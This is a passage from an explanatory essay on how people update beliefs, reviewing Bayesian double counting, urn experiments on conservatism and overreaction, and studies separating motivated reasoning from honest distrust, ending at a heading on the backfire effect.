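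One reader replied that a strong prior can't do this on its own. Under Bayes' rule, a very low prior for polar bears makes each update small, but a clump of white fur still counts in their favour, and enough fur will outweigh the prior. If the belief gets stronger instead, there must be some other mistake, which Alexander doesn't specify.

The most likely error is counting the prior twice. Suppose your fear of dogs is as strong as if you had met 99 dangerous dogs and one safe one. You now meet a calm dog, and safe dogs are ten times as likely to be calm as dangerous ones. So far, you have correctly lowered the odds that this dog is dangerous from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which still makes it 91% likely to be dangerous.

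The encounter is slight evidence that dogs in general are safer than you thought, so your estimate of the proportion of dangerous dogs should fall from 99% to 98.9%. But suppose you count this dog as dangerous because you judged it to be. You now have 100 dangerous dogs out of 101, and your estimate rises to 99.01%. If you do the same with every calm dog, your estimate keeps rising, and after a hundred of them it is 99.5% when it should be about 55%.

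The verdict "dangerous" came mostly from your prior, so you are using the prior to support itself, as Ye's newspaper reader would be. But that reader would only return to the old credence, while you end up above it. A flat-earther does the same as you if he judges a satellite film fake because the Earth is flat, then counts it among NASA's fakes as further proof of the cover-up.

Another reader suggested a different mechanism, in which people can consider only a few hypotheses at once and add new ones when the existing ones fit badly. If "there are no polar bears here, but people keep sending me bad evidence of them" fits well enough, a person may never consider "there are polar bears here", and evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis they aren't considering. On this account, the cure for a trapped prior would be to get the person to take the missing possibility seriously before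 showing them more evidence.

Alexander concedes that enough evidence could probably shift any of these priors, and that they are trapped only relative to the evidence an ordinary person is likely to meet. That would fit the second explanation better than double counting, because someone who counts every calm dog as a dangerous one could meet a million of them without improving. Such a person needs to update on what each dog did instead of on their own verdict about it.

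## Experiments in which the correct change of belief is known

We can say that someone changed their mind too little only if we know how much they should have changed it. This is hard to know for a satellite film of the globe, because people disagree about how likely the film is to be fake. Since the 1960s, psychologists have avoided this problem by asking people about urns of coloured chips, where Bayes' rule gives an exact answer.

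Ward Edwards, the psychologist who pioneered these experiments, described a typical problem. There are two urns, each with millions of chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 70% blue and 30% red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws 12 chips from it, eight red and four blue. How likely is it that they picked the mostly red urn? The right answer is 97%, but most people guess 70% or 80%, according to *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a review of this research.

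Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red urn by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, and the remaining four multiply the odds by about 30. So only the difference between the numbers of red and blue chips matters, but people tend to judge by the proportion of each colour. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a similar problem with two decks of cards. In every draw, two-thirds of the cards pointed to the same deck. When the draw was 4 cards against 2, the correct probability for that deck was 80%, and the median answer was 68%. When it was 40 against 20, the correct probability was 99.9999%, and the median answer was 70%.

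### Too little weight on the evidence, and too little on the prior

Psychologists called this tendency conservatism. But Kahneman and Tversky found an error that seems to go the other way. In a 1973 experiment, people read a short personality sketch of someone from a group of engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely that person was to be an engineer. They gave nearly the same answers whether the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse. They gave the sketch too much influence over their answer and the prior too little, an error called base-rate neglect.

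The two findings are compatible, as Benjamin explains using a formula from the economist David Grether:

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{likelihood ratio})^{c} \times (\text{prior odds})^{d}$$

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has *c* and *d* both equal to 1. People usually have a *c* below 1, which is conservatism, and a *d* below 1, which is base-rate neglect. Urn experiments often make both urns equally likely at the start, so the prior odds are 1 and *d* makes no difference. Benjamin combined these results from 16 papers and estimated *c* at 0.20, or 0.38 when the experimenters paid people for accuracy. For a single draw the average *c* was 0.70, so people are much worse at adding up evidence than at judging one piece of it.

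As before, 20-fold counterevidence should take you from 99% to 83%. If your *c* is 0.38, you treat the evidence as only about 3-fold, and your credence falls to 97%. But if you also have a *d* of 0.5 (a made-up figure), you treat your prior odds of 99 to 1 as about 10 to 1 and end up at 76%. You have changed your mind too much, even though you gave the evidence too little weight.

### Knowing which way to move but not how far

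Almost all the evidence for conservatism came from fairly strong signals. In every single-draw experiment that Benjamin reviewed, the draw pointed to the right urn at least 60% of the time. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler suspected that people would overreact to weaker signals.

In their model, people can easily tell which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. Since they know that their estimate is rough, they adjust it towards the strength they would expect of a typical piece of evidence. This makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence seem weaker. If *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average perceived strength in one version of the model is

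$$\hat{S} = k\,S^{\beta}$$

with β between 0 and 1. The closer β is to 0, the less people notice differences in strength.

In the first experiment, 500 people each saw 12 cards, one at a time, and judged which of two decks each card came from. The experimenters varied the decks so that the weakest cards were almost uninformative and the strongest pointed to the right deck 95% of the time. People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreaction to underreaction when a card pointed to the right deck about 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. When the two decks were identical and the card meant nothing, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so the overreaction to weak cards wasn't just reluctance to leave a credence unchanged.

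A second experiment with another 500 people also varied the prior, by sometimes using three or four decks. The switch came at 68%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, and people neglected the prior only slightly.

The estimates from the first experiment are *k* = 0.88 and β = 0.76. With these numbers, people would treat evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 as if the ratio were about 7.6. Someone who started at 99% would therefore fall to 93% instead of 83%.

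People overreact to weak evidence, however. Suppose a person watches 30 unrelated videos, each 1.1 times as likely to exist if the Earth is flat as if it is round. Together they should multiply the odds of a flat Earth by about 17. If the person exaggerates each one as the formula predicts, the odds rise by a factor of about 80, far more than one strong report would lower them. This is an extrapolation, and people may exaggerate less when they see many pieces of evidence. Augenblick and colleagues found that several cards shown together moved people less than one card of the same total strength. But they also found that people who could buy cards bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

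The pattern was clearer among people who did badly on a test of careful thinking, and in the early rounds, before people had practised. We would expect this if the pattern arises because people find it hard to judge the strength of evidence.

### Basketball, betting and share prices

Card problems resemble a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also recruited 500 American basketball fans. Each fan read about a situation in a game, such as a team leading by one point with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in a quarter, along with that team's real chance of winning. They then learned whether the next shot went in and gave a new estimate of that chance, and did the same for three more possessions. A website that calculates chances from past games supplied the right answers.

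A basket in the last quarter is much stronger evidence of who will win than a basket in the first. The fans knew this, but they underestimated the difference. They gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds, switching from overreaction to underreaction in about the third quarter. In the fitted curve, the switch comes at a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, well below the 1.8 and 2.1 in the card experiments. So the switch doesn't happen at a fixed strength of evidence. It probably depends on the strength people are used to.

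For real markets, nobody knows the correct credence at each moment, so Augenblick and colleagues used a consequence of Bayes' rule that doesn't require knowing it. They measured the movement of a credence by adding up the squares of its changes, and its uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the credence. If someone follows Bayes' rule, their movement equals, on average, the fall in their uncertainty. For example, someone who goes straight from 50% to certainty moves by 0.25, and their uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0. Someone who goes up three percentage points and back down has moved with no fall in uncertainty, and people who do this a lot are overreacting.

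The researchers applied this to over 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events. In all five sports, the odds moved too much early in the game, when news is weak, and too little near the end. In basketball, the switch from too much to too little came around the end of the third quarter, as in the experiment. They found the same pattern in the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These prices imply probabilities for where the index will be on a given date. The probabilities moved too much until about ten trading days before that date, and slightly too little from then on.

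Market prices are weaker evidence about individual minds than the experiments are, because they combine the beliefs of many traders with their attitudes to risk. Neglecting the prior can also cause too much movement, and sluggish prices may reflect the difficulty of trading. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information* (2026), a study of live basketball markets, found that prices underreacted less to eye-catching events, such as three-point shots, than to other events when trading was easy, but more when it was hard. Still, the experiments don't have these problems, and they show the same pattern.

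### When the pattern breaks down

The number of possibilities matters as well as strength. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) varied the number of bags that a coloured ball might have come from, between 2 and 11. People generally underreacted with two bags, but most overreacted with three, and the overreaction grew with every increase in the number.

Ba and colleagues think people overreact because they can't keep many possibilities in mind and so concentrate on the one that the evidence suggests most strongly, and underreact because they process the evidence imprecisely. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good, with a 70% chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30% chance. If it rises, your credence that it is good should go from 50% to 70%. Now suppose there are five equally likely types, with chances of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. A rise should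 take your credence in the best type only from 20% to 28%, but people who think mainly about that type will raise theirs too far.

Ba and colleagues also found that people overreact to evidence that contradicts their prior and underreact to evidence that fits it, even with only two possibilities. If you believe that the asset has an 80% chance of being good and its price then falls, your confidence should drop to 63%. People tend to drop further. We would expect dogmatists to do the opposite, but these people had only just learned the prior from the experimenter and had no reason to be attached to it.

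Whether people underreact or overreact to evidence also depends on how the question is asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), people saw a month's share price growth for a firm that was either good, with average growth of 100, or bad, with average growth of 0. Some questions asked how likely the firm was to be good, and others asked for a forecast of next month's growth. The correct answers are the same number, since someone who is 70% sure that the firm is good should forecast growth of 70. But people underreacted in 61% of answers to the first question and overreacted in 24%, while they underreacted in 40% of forecasts and overreacted in 54%.

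People seem to have used different shortcuts for the two questions. When judging the firm, they left the prior unchanged 30% of the time. When forecasting, they often answered as if they were certain which type of firm it was, or just repeated the growth they had seen. Mistakes in the arithmetic that connects the two questions don't fully explain their answers, because showing people their own answers to the first question made little difference.

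In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (2026), Bastianello and Imas explain such differences by supposing that the strength of evidence depends on several features, some of which people neglect more than others. In the experiments they describe in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (2025), the evidence was a jump in a firm's profits, and its strength depended on the size of the jump and on how long such jumps usually last. When jumps last a long time, one good month is weak evidence that the firm is good. By their formula, the evidence from a large jump at such a firm can be only about a third as strong as the evidence from a jump a tenth of the size at a firm where jumps fade quickly. People judging whether a firm was good noticed the size of the jump but ignored how long jumps last, so they could overreact to large jumps as well as small ones.

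A viewer who notices how impressive a film is, but not how easily someone could have made it, would make the same mistake.

People do not always underreact to ordinary urn evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) presented the same evidence as draws from an urn or as clues in a story, and found overreaction in every version. Among the people whose answers best fitted a version of Bayes' rule, the typical reaction was about twice as strong as it should have been with the urn and about three times as strong with one version of the story. This research as a whole therefore does not show that people are generally stubborn or that they generally jump to conclusions.

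### Slow updating without a motive

Participants have no reason to prefer that a chip came from one urn rather than another, and in many of these experiments they are paid for accuracy, yet they often underreact to strong evidence. So a flat-earther who watches a satellite film and changes his mind less than he should may only be bad at judging how strong the evidence is, as most of us are. His reaction doesn't by itself show that he is protecting a belief he likes.

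Researchers can also mistake ordinary errors for wishful ones. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) measured several biases in the same people at once and found that biases towards a preferred answer looked less common once the analysis accounted for the other biases.

Some of the underreaction may not be an error. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) shows that a person who departs from Bayes' rule in certain ways behaves exactly like someone who follows it but doesn't completely trust what they have been told. Suppose a card should have a likelihood ratio of 20, but you think there is a 15% chance that the experimenter is tricking you and the card means nothing. You should then treat the ratio as about 7.7, which is almost exactly what the estimates from the first card experiment imply. But distrust of this kind can't be the whole explanation,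 because it should also make weak cards seem weaker, whereas people exaggerated them.

### What the urns leave out

An experimenter tells people how many red chips are in each urn, and so how reliable a red chip is as evidence. Outside the experiment, people are usually arguing about how reliable the evidence is. The two viewers who say "it must be faked" would probably agree about what a genuine film shows.

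When the strength of evidence is unknown, it can be correct to react weakly to evidence that looks very strong. *Huge If True* (Graeber, Roth and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose profits beat analysts' forecasts by 1% of its share price. Investors will reasonably conclude that the company is worth a bit more than they thought. If profits beat the forecasts by 100% of the share price, they will instead wonder whether the figure is a good guide to the company's value. Large changes in value are rare, so a huge surprise is evidence that surprises of this kind don't mean much. Jaynes reasoned in a similar way about Mrs Stewart's telepathy.

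By this reasoning, people who are less sure how to interpret the figures should react more to small surprises and less to large ones. Graeber and colleagues tested this on almost 900 Americans with share-trading accounts, and gave some of them extra text to read and only 40 seconds to answer. These people were about a quarter more sensitive to small surprises, but about a quarter less sensitive over the whole range. Across nearly 250,000 real profit announcements, the share prices of companies that were harder to value showed the same pattern. These prices didn't later correct any more than other companies' did, which suggests investors weren't making a mistake.

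So we can't use the urn results to measure how far people fall short when they dismiss real evidence. Someone who treats 20-fold evidence as 8-fold in an urn experiment is wrong, but outside the laboratory, when the quality of the evidence is uncertain, the same person may be giving it about the weight it deserves, or far too much.

The priors in urn experiments are also artificial. Augenblick and colleagues point out that being told something is 80% likely may not affect people in the same way as coming to believe it through experience. Participants also didn't grow up with their beliefs about the urn, and they don't have friends who share them.

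In *Weighting Models*, people had to judge between rival explanations of how the data came about, as someone does when deciding whether a film is genuine or part of a cover-up. They often became more certain of a conclusion whatever the data were. Bayesian updating rules this out, because if one result makes a conclusion more likely, some other possible result must make it less likely. The participants made this error even though they had no prior belief to defend, as a flat-earther does.

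## Experiments that try to separate motivated reasoning from honest distrust

The urn experiments can't show how people reason when they have something to lose by changing their minds. A flat-earther may have friends, a reputation and a video channel that depend on his belief. When he says that a satellite film is fake, he may honestly distrust NASA, or he may be engaging in motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Asking him won't show which, because the legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, describes motivated reasoning as unconscious, so a motivated flat-earther would also say that he distrusts NASA.

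### Two studies of the death penalty

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half the students the before-and-after study found a deterrent effect, and for the other half the neighbouring-states study did. If students on both sides preferred the study that agreed with them, the quality of its method couldn't be the reason.

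The students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave an average of 1.4 to the study that agreed with them and −1.8 to the one that didn't. Opponents gave 0.1 to the study that agreed with them and −2.1 to the other. Both sides then said that the reading had strengthened their original views. *Knowledge through social networks*, a paper on how groups become polarized, treats this experiment as the strongest case for calling people irrational when their views drift apart.

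The ratings are weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than they seem, because a reasonable person will also think worse of an unwelcome study, even when its method is the same. Suppose you are 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. You think 70% of studies are sound and always get the right answer, and the other 30% are faulty and get it right half the time. If a study finds no deterrence, you should be 68% sure that it is faulty. If it finds deterrence, you should be only 19% sure. But reading the unwelcome study should also lower your confidence in deterrence from 90% to 61%, and reading the welcome one should bring it back to 90%. Ending up above 90% after reading both is harder to justify, although Jern, Chang and Kemp showed that it can be reasonable for people with more complicated beliefs about researchers.

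We don't know that anyone ended up above 90%, because Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students how much their attitudes had changed instead of measuring the attitudes before and after. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of how people judge research on violent video games, later researchers found the same thing when they asked people to report their own change. When they measured the change directly, the two sides didn't move apart and, if anything, moved slightly closer together.

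People can criticize a study and still learn from it. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee read research that linked heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They criticized the research more than other readers did, but they became a good deal more worried about getting the disease.

### Why the same behaviour fits two explanations

Researchers who measure a change in belief properly still have to explain it. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, imagine a climate sceptic who reads a scientific report on global warming and an article calling it a hoax, and believes the article. He could have reached the same belief in either of two ways. He may have judged both texts by whether they supported what he already thought, or he may have tried hard to get the right answer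 but trusted the news source and not the scientists.

If someone doubts global warming because he distrusts scientists, they could try to earn his trust or find a messenger he already believes. But a more credible messenger won't help much if he needs global warming to be false.

Druckman and McGrath think many famous results could reflect either motivated reasoning or honest distrust. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. Perhaps the knowledgeable Republicans were better at defending their beliefs, or perhaps they had heard more reasons to distrust climate scientists. People's preference for news sources that agree with them is also hard to interpret, because people tend to find such sources credible. Druckman and McGrath say there is little clear evidence on whether motivated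 reasoning is common or rare.

People can process information fairly and still not reach the truth. In an experiment by Sander van der Linden, a climate conspiracy video made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe in the scientific consensus. The viewers were responding to bad evidence. This would also be the most charitable account of the people at the flat-earth conference who stopped believing the Earth is round because of YouTube.

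### The believer's Bayesian twin

The political scientist Andrew Little proved in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* that more careful experiments alone can't solve this problem. For anyone who has a directional motive, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion, but also cares about being accurate, there could be someone without that wish who would hold exactly the same beliefs after seeing any evidence. Little calls this second person a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent".

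The reason is easiest to see in odds. Suppose that wishing multiplies the odds you give a claim by some number *m*. Then

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times m \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

We can multiply these in any order, so we can't distinguish a person with a wish of strength *m* from a person who has no wish but whose prior odds were *m* times higher.

For example, Ann's evidence supports only even odds that her party's candidate is honest, but her strong wish that he is honest multiplies those odds by 9. Bob doesn't care either way, but his earlier evidence supports odds of 9 to 1. Both say they are 90% sure the candidate is honest. Then a report comes out that is 20 times likelier if he is a crook, and both fall to 31%. They will keep agreeing whatever they read next, so an experimenter who only shows them evidence and records their beliefs can never tell whose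 belief is motivated.

Little's proof also covers beliefs about several things at once, such as whether the candidate is honest and whether the newspaper is. So if Ann's wish makes her think badly of the newspaper, she has a twin who already thought badly of it. The result is equally a problem for people who defend the public's rationality, because a Bayesian explanation for someone's behaviour doesn't show that they had no motive.

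But the proof holds only if the wish acts like a fixed addition to the prior. It doesn't cover a wish that distorts each new piece of evidence as it arrives, or that determines which pieces a person notices and remembers. The published version appeared in *Political Behavior* in 2025 under the more hopeful title *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating*.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, review designs that can separate motivated reasoning from honest distrust. Experimenters can use evidence whose reliability everyone knows, as in the urn experiments, and compare people's answers with the correct one. They can give people good and bad news of equal strength and see whether they respond equally to both. They can also change the order in which people receive evidence, since order doesn't affect the final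 belief of someone who follows Bayes' rule.

All of these experiments can detect a wish only if it distorts how a person responds to new evidence. If Ann's wish affected her beliefs only before she entered the laboratory, she will pass every test. Little and Nunnari think that this kind of motive is nearly impossible to detect but also less harmful in the long run, because enough shared evidence would eventually outweigh it. A wish that distorts the response to each new piece of evidence could keep two people disagreeing indefinitely.

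### Thaler's news from an unknown source

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment in which someone who follows Bayes' rule should learn nothing about whether to trust a source. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, describes a procedure that works like this:

1. You read a factual question with a numerical answer. One question says that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asks for the figure in 2016, at the end of his presidency.
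2. You give a guess that you think is equally likely to be too high or too low. You also say how wide a range you would need to be 50% sure of including the answer. The payments are set up so that honest answers earn the most on average.
3. A computer picks one of two sources at random. True News always tells the truth, and Fake News always says something false. You know this, but you don't know which source the computer has picked.
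4. The source tells you that the answer is greater than your guess, or that it is less.
5. You say how likely you think it is that the message came from True News, and again you earn more on average by being honest.

Suppose you answer 100 such questions and, as you expect, your guess is too low on 50 and too high on the other 50. If each source handles half of each group, True News correctly sends "greater" for 25 of the low guesses, and Fake News falsely sends "greater" for 25 of the high ones. "Greater" therefore comes equally often from each source, and so does "less". The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message shouldn't affect how much you trust the source.

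This holds however confident you are about crime or anything else, because the message is always about your own midpoint. Someone who makes the errors from the urn experiments, giving evidence too little weight or neglecting the prior, will still trust "greater" and "less" equally. Distrust of the media doesn't matter either, since it would apply to both messages. People who trust one message more than the other probably do so because they like what it says.

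Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 with 987 Americans, who answered questions on nine political topics, including climate change, guns, refugees and racial discrimination. On the crime question, for example, he expected Republicans to prefer "greater" and Democrats to prefer "less". On average, people thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than a message that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger for stronger partisans. It appeared again in a second experiment a year later. People also trusted the message more if it said they had done better on the quiz than they thought.

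The average answer was about 57%, so the 9-point gap is roughly the difference between 62% and 53%. People acted as if every message came with a little extra evidence for what their party would like, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. For the strongest partisans, the figures imply a gap of about 14 points and a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

People had been leaning towards welcome answers before the experiment, so their guesses tended to be wrong in the welcome direction, and a true message was often unwelcome. On political topics they trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News, but not on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States.

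Thaler tested several other explanations. One is that people were just cheering for their party. Someone doing only that would have done so in the first guess and had no reason to move further, but when half of the people guessed again after seeing the message, they moved their guesses more readily towards the welcome side. Another explanation is that people hadn't thought hard about their first guess, and the message made them think again and remember more facts that suited their party. Thaler can't completely rule this out, although people spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages.

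The result applies only to some kinds of wishes. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler used the same method on questions where nearly everyone would prefer one answer, such as how many people survive cancer. People didn't trust good news more than bad news. So wanting something to be true isn't enough to cause motivated reasoning. The belief also seems to need to be tied to the person somehow, like beliefs about their own politics or ability.

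### Does being clever make it worse?

In surveys, the Democrats and Republicans who disagree most about facts like global warming are often the best educated and the best at reasoning. Kahan explains this by saying that everyone uses their abilities to defend their side, and people with more ability do it better. If he is right, teaching flat-earthers to reason more carefully could make them harder to persuade.

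In Dan Kahan's best-known experiment, published in 2017 with Ellen Peters and others, 1,111 Americans interpreted a small table of results. Of the patients who used a new skin cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Far more people got better with the cream than without it, so many readers think it works. But only 75% of those who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. As expected, people who were good with numbers were more likely to notice this.

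Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime fell in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In this version, people who were good with numbers tended to get the right answer only when it suited their politics. The gap between the two parties was widest among the people who were best with numbers.

In an earlier experiment, in 2013, Kahan used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Kahan told some people that those who accept climate change do better on the test, and told others that sceptics do better. People on the left thought the test was more valid in the first case and people on the right in the second, and this difference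 was largest among those who had scored highest.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, object that these designs change two things at once. A result that makes your party look bad usually also contradicts your specific beliefs about the issue, and people reason differently about conclusions they find implausible even when the subject isn't political. If you are sure that climate sceptics are careless thinkers, your belief implies that a test on which they excel is probably a bad test of careful thinking. Someone who thinks handgun bans reduce crime may look again at a table that seems to show otherwise, and Kelly partly defends this sort of extra scrutiny.

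Tappin and colleagues used evidence of known strength. About 500 Americans rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. Half the statements would please Democrats if true, and half would please Republicans. After each rating, participants saw TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was correct two times out of three. They later rated the statements again. Somebody who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to 75%, and the researchers measured how far each person ended up from the correct figure.

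People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were closer to the correct answers overall. They responded more to welcome signals and less to unwelcome ones than low scorers did, as Kahan's theory predicts. But this was mainly because low scorers responded too much to unwelcome signals and too little to welcome ones, the opposite of partisan bias. The high scorers weren't noticeably more biased in either direction.

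Kahan could reply that this design gives people no chance to use their reasoning skill, because they can find loopholes in a table or an argument but not in the word FALSE. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that their simple signals differ from the arguments used in earlier experiments. This leaves open whether Kahan's result holds up when people have something to pick apart.

The results are mixed. Tappin and colleagues list several experiments that reproduced the pattern in Kahan's studies and one, by Lind and others in 2018, that seems not to fit. Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, repeated the numerical task but offered some people a small payment for reporting accurately what they had learned. They found that part of the partisan difference was in what people were willing to say, not in what they had learned from the numbers. In 2023 Michael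 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tried the numerical task on a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The claim that clever people are more biased therefore looks doubtful, but there is much better evidence that the parties disagree most among educated people, perhaps because educated people have read more, and have read different things.

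### Giving people a motive at random

Partisans differ in so many ways that researchers can't easily tell which difference explains their disagreement. A more direct test is to randomly give some people a reason to want a particular conclusion. If the groups with and without that reason start out alike, different priors can't explain why their beliefs later diverge.

Little and Nunnari ran two such experiments, each with 1,500 Americans. They used real state ballot proposals with supporters in both parties, such as a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. In the first experiment, people read a reason for or against a proposal. They also saw a list of politicians on each side, which made it look as though either their own party or the other one supported the proposal. Some saw the list before the reason and others saw it after.

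If people want their party to be right, the list should have more influence when they see it before the reason, because only then can it affect how they read the reason. But the list had no more influence when it came first. The estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction, and the data rule out an increase of even one point. In either order, people were about 12 points more likely to say they would vote for a proposal that their own party seemed to support, while seeing a reason in favour instead of one against raised support by about 4 points. They also thought better of reasons that fitted what they already believed. People seem to have treated their party's opinion as information, which is sensible if they think their party is usually right, although other researchers might have taken these effects as proof of bias.

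In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned each person to write an argument for or against the proposal, with a bonus if it was persuasive, and told them nothing about the parties. Everyone read four pieces of information before writing, but only some knew their side while reading. Those who learned their side after reading were 7 points more likely to support the proposal if they had to argue for it than against it. For those who knew their side before reading, the difference was about 12 points.

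About half of the extra 5 points built up during the reading. People who knew their side also made more use of the information that helped it when they wrote. Their memory for that information was barely better, so they don't seem to have forgotten the rest. This can be explained without supposing that they wanted the proposal to be good. They needed arguments, so they paid attention to what they could use, and then believed it a bit too much because they didn't allow for having looked at one side more closely. This is still a directional bias, but giving people a side to argue could quickly produce it in anybody.

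People in political arguments have usually chosen their own side. Little and Nunnari also picked proposals that few people cared about, because nobody would believe that both parties support the same policy on abortion. So the first experiment doesn't show that partisans are fair about the issues that matter most to them, which is where Thaler found a bias.

Vittorio Merola, another political scientist, tries to create the motive without mentioning politics. Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* describes an experiment in which over 2,000 Americans answered questions in one survey and came back about a week later. Merola then told them, at random, that they had done well or badly, or that their answers were like or unlike other people's. This was meant to vary their need to feel good about themselves and their need to belong, which may make people cling to their party's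 beliefs. The participants then played ten rounds of a game in which they received signals of known reliability about unemployment and government deficits under different presidents, and could earn money for accuracy.

This gets closer to the motive than showing people political messages does, but it has a similar flaw. If you hear that you did badly on a quiz, or that most people disagreed with you, you have some reason to trust your judgement less as well as a reason to feel bad. If you then learn more quickly from the signals, you might just have become more modest.

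Finiasz's 2026 doctoral dissertation at Duke University, *Costly Social Commitments in Early Childhood*, handles this better. Children aged four and five chose an explanation for what caused something, then joined a team whose members had all chosen the same one. Some learned that they had to keep believing it to stay on the team. The others also had teammates who shared their belief, but membership depended on something else, such as having made the same first guess. Then all the children saw clear evidence that the explanation was wrong.

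Most children changed their minds if their place on the team didn't depend on the belief. Children who had to keep the belief to stay on the team were much more likely to stick to it, even when their teammates were out of the room. The difference must come from needing the belief to stay on the team rather than from trusting teammates' opinions, because every child had teammates who agreed.

It is less clear what the children privately thought. A four-year-old who has promised to believe something may tell an adult they believe it just to keep the promise. Maryland Today (2026) reports on another experiment, in which children from five to nine tended to side with their group's claims against the evidence. They did this much less when they were rewarded for telling the truth or could answer privately. So at least some of their loyalty was only in what they said, as with the adults Khanna and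 Sood studied.

Confer, Champ and colleagues (2025), in *Group membership biases children's evaluation of evidence*, studied 262 children aged four to six, who joined one of two groups or neither. Children in a group found evidence more convincing if it supported their group's belief and less convincing if it didn't, which led them to false conclusions. Trust may be part of the explanation, because a child who hears that their group believes something has a reason, though a weak one, to think it's true.

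### How much is left for motive to explain

People have less scope for honest distrust when the evidence is hard to dispute. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a British survey that was under way when a video unexpectedly came out about "Partygate", the scandal over parties that government staff held during the Covid lockdowns. Even supporters of the governing party rated the government lower after the video, so wanting their party to be innocent wasn't enough to make them ignore evidence that few people could call fake. Onishi argues that partisans are less likely to protect their side when misconduct is severe, the evidence is clear and it is obvious who is responsible.

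We can use Thaler's numbers to roughly compare motive with other causes of error. The person who should fall from 99% to 83% on meeting 20-fold counterevidence would fall only to 93% if they underrated it as people did in the card experiments. If they also wanted to keep the belief, and this motive had the strength Thaler measured, they would fall only to 94%. The motive would add about one percentage point to an error of ten.

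Now suppose they do no wishful thinking and make no arithmetical mistakes, but think there is a 50% chance that whoever produced the evidence would have faked it. Their confidence will then fall only to 98%. Distrust can therefore protect a belief much better than wishful thinking of this size. A flat-earther who sincerely believes that NASA fakes its pictures needs little or no motive to dismiss one.

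Motives could matter more than this estimate suggests, because it leaves out two possible effects. First, the wish might act again with each new message. Thaler's participants got only one message per question, but if the wish multiplied the odds by an extra 1.2 with every message on the same question, ten messages would add a factor of about 6. Evidence that was only 1.1 times likelier if the belief was false would then make the believer more confident instead of less. This might happen to people who follow the news about their cause every day, though nobody has measured whether the effect accumulates.

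The other is that the distrust itself may come from a motive. As Little showed, an opinion of NASA already shaped by a wish looks exactly like one reached honestly. These studies measure how much people distort new evidence during the few minutes they are watched, and most people seem to do this only a little. The experiments can't show why someone came to distrust astronomers ten years ago. If Little and Nunnari are right about arguing, the flat-earthers most likely to have distorted the evidence are those who make the videos, since they have spent years looking for arguments for one side. The people who only watch the videos may be no more motivated than the rest of us.

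## Experiments that try to change people's minds

Other researchers have given people good evidence against something they already believed, such as a claim about a war or an assassination, to see whether they would change their minds. For much of the 2010s, the best-known finding was that people ended up believing the claim more strongly.

### The backfire effect

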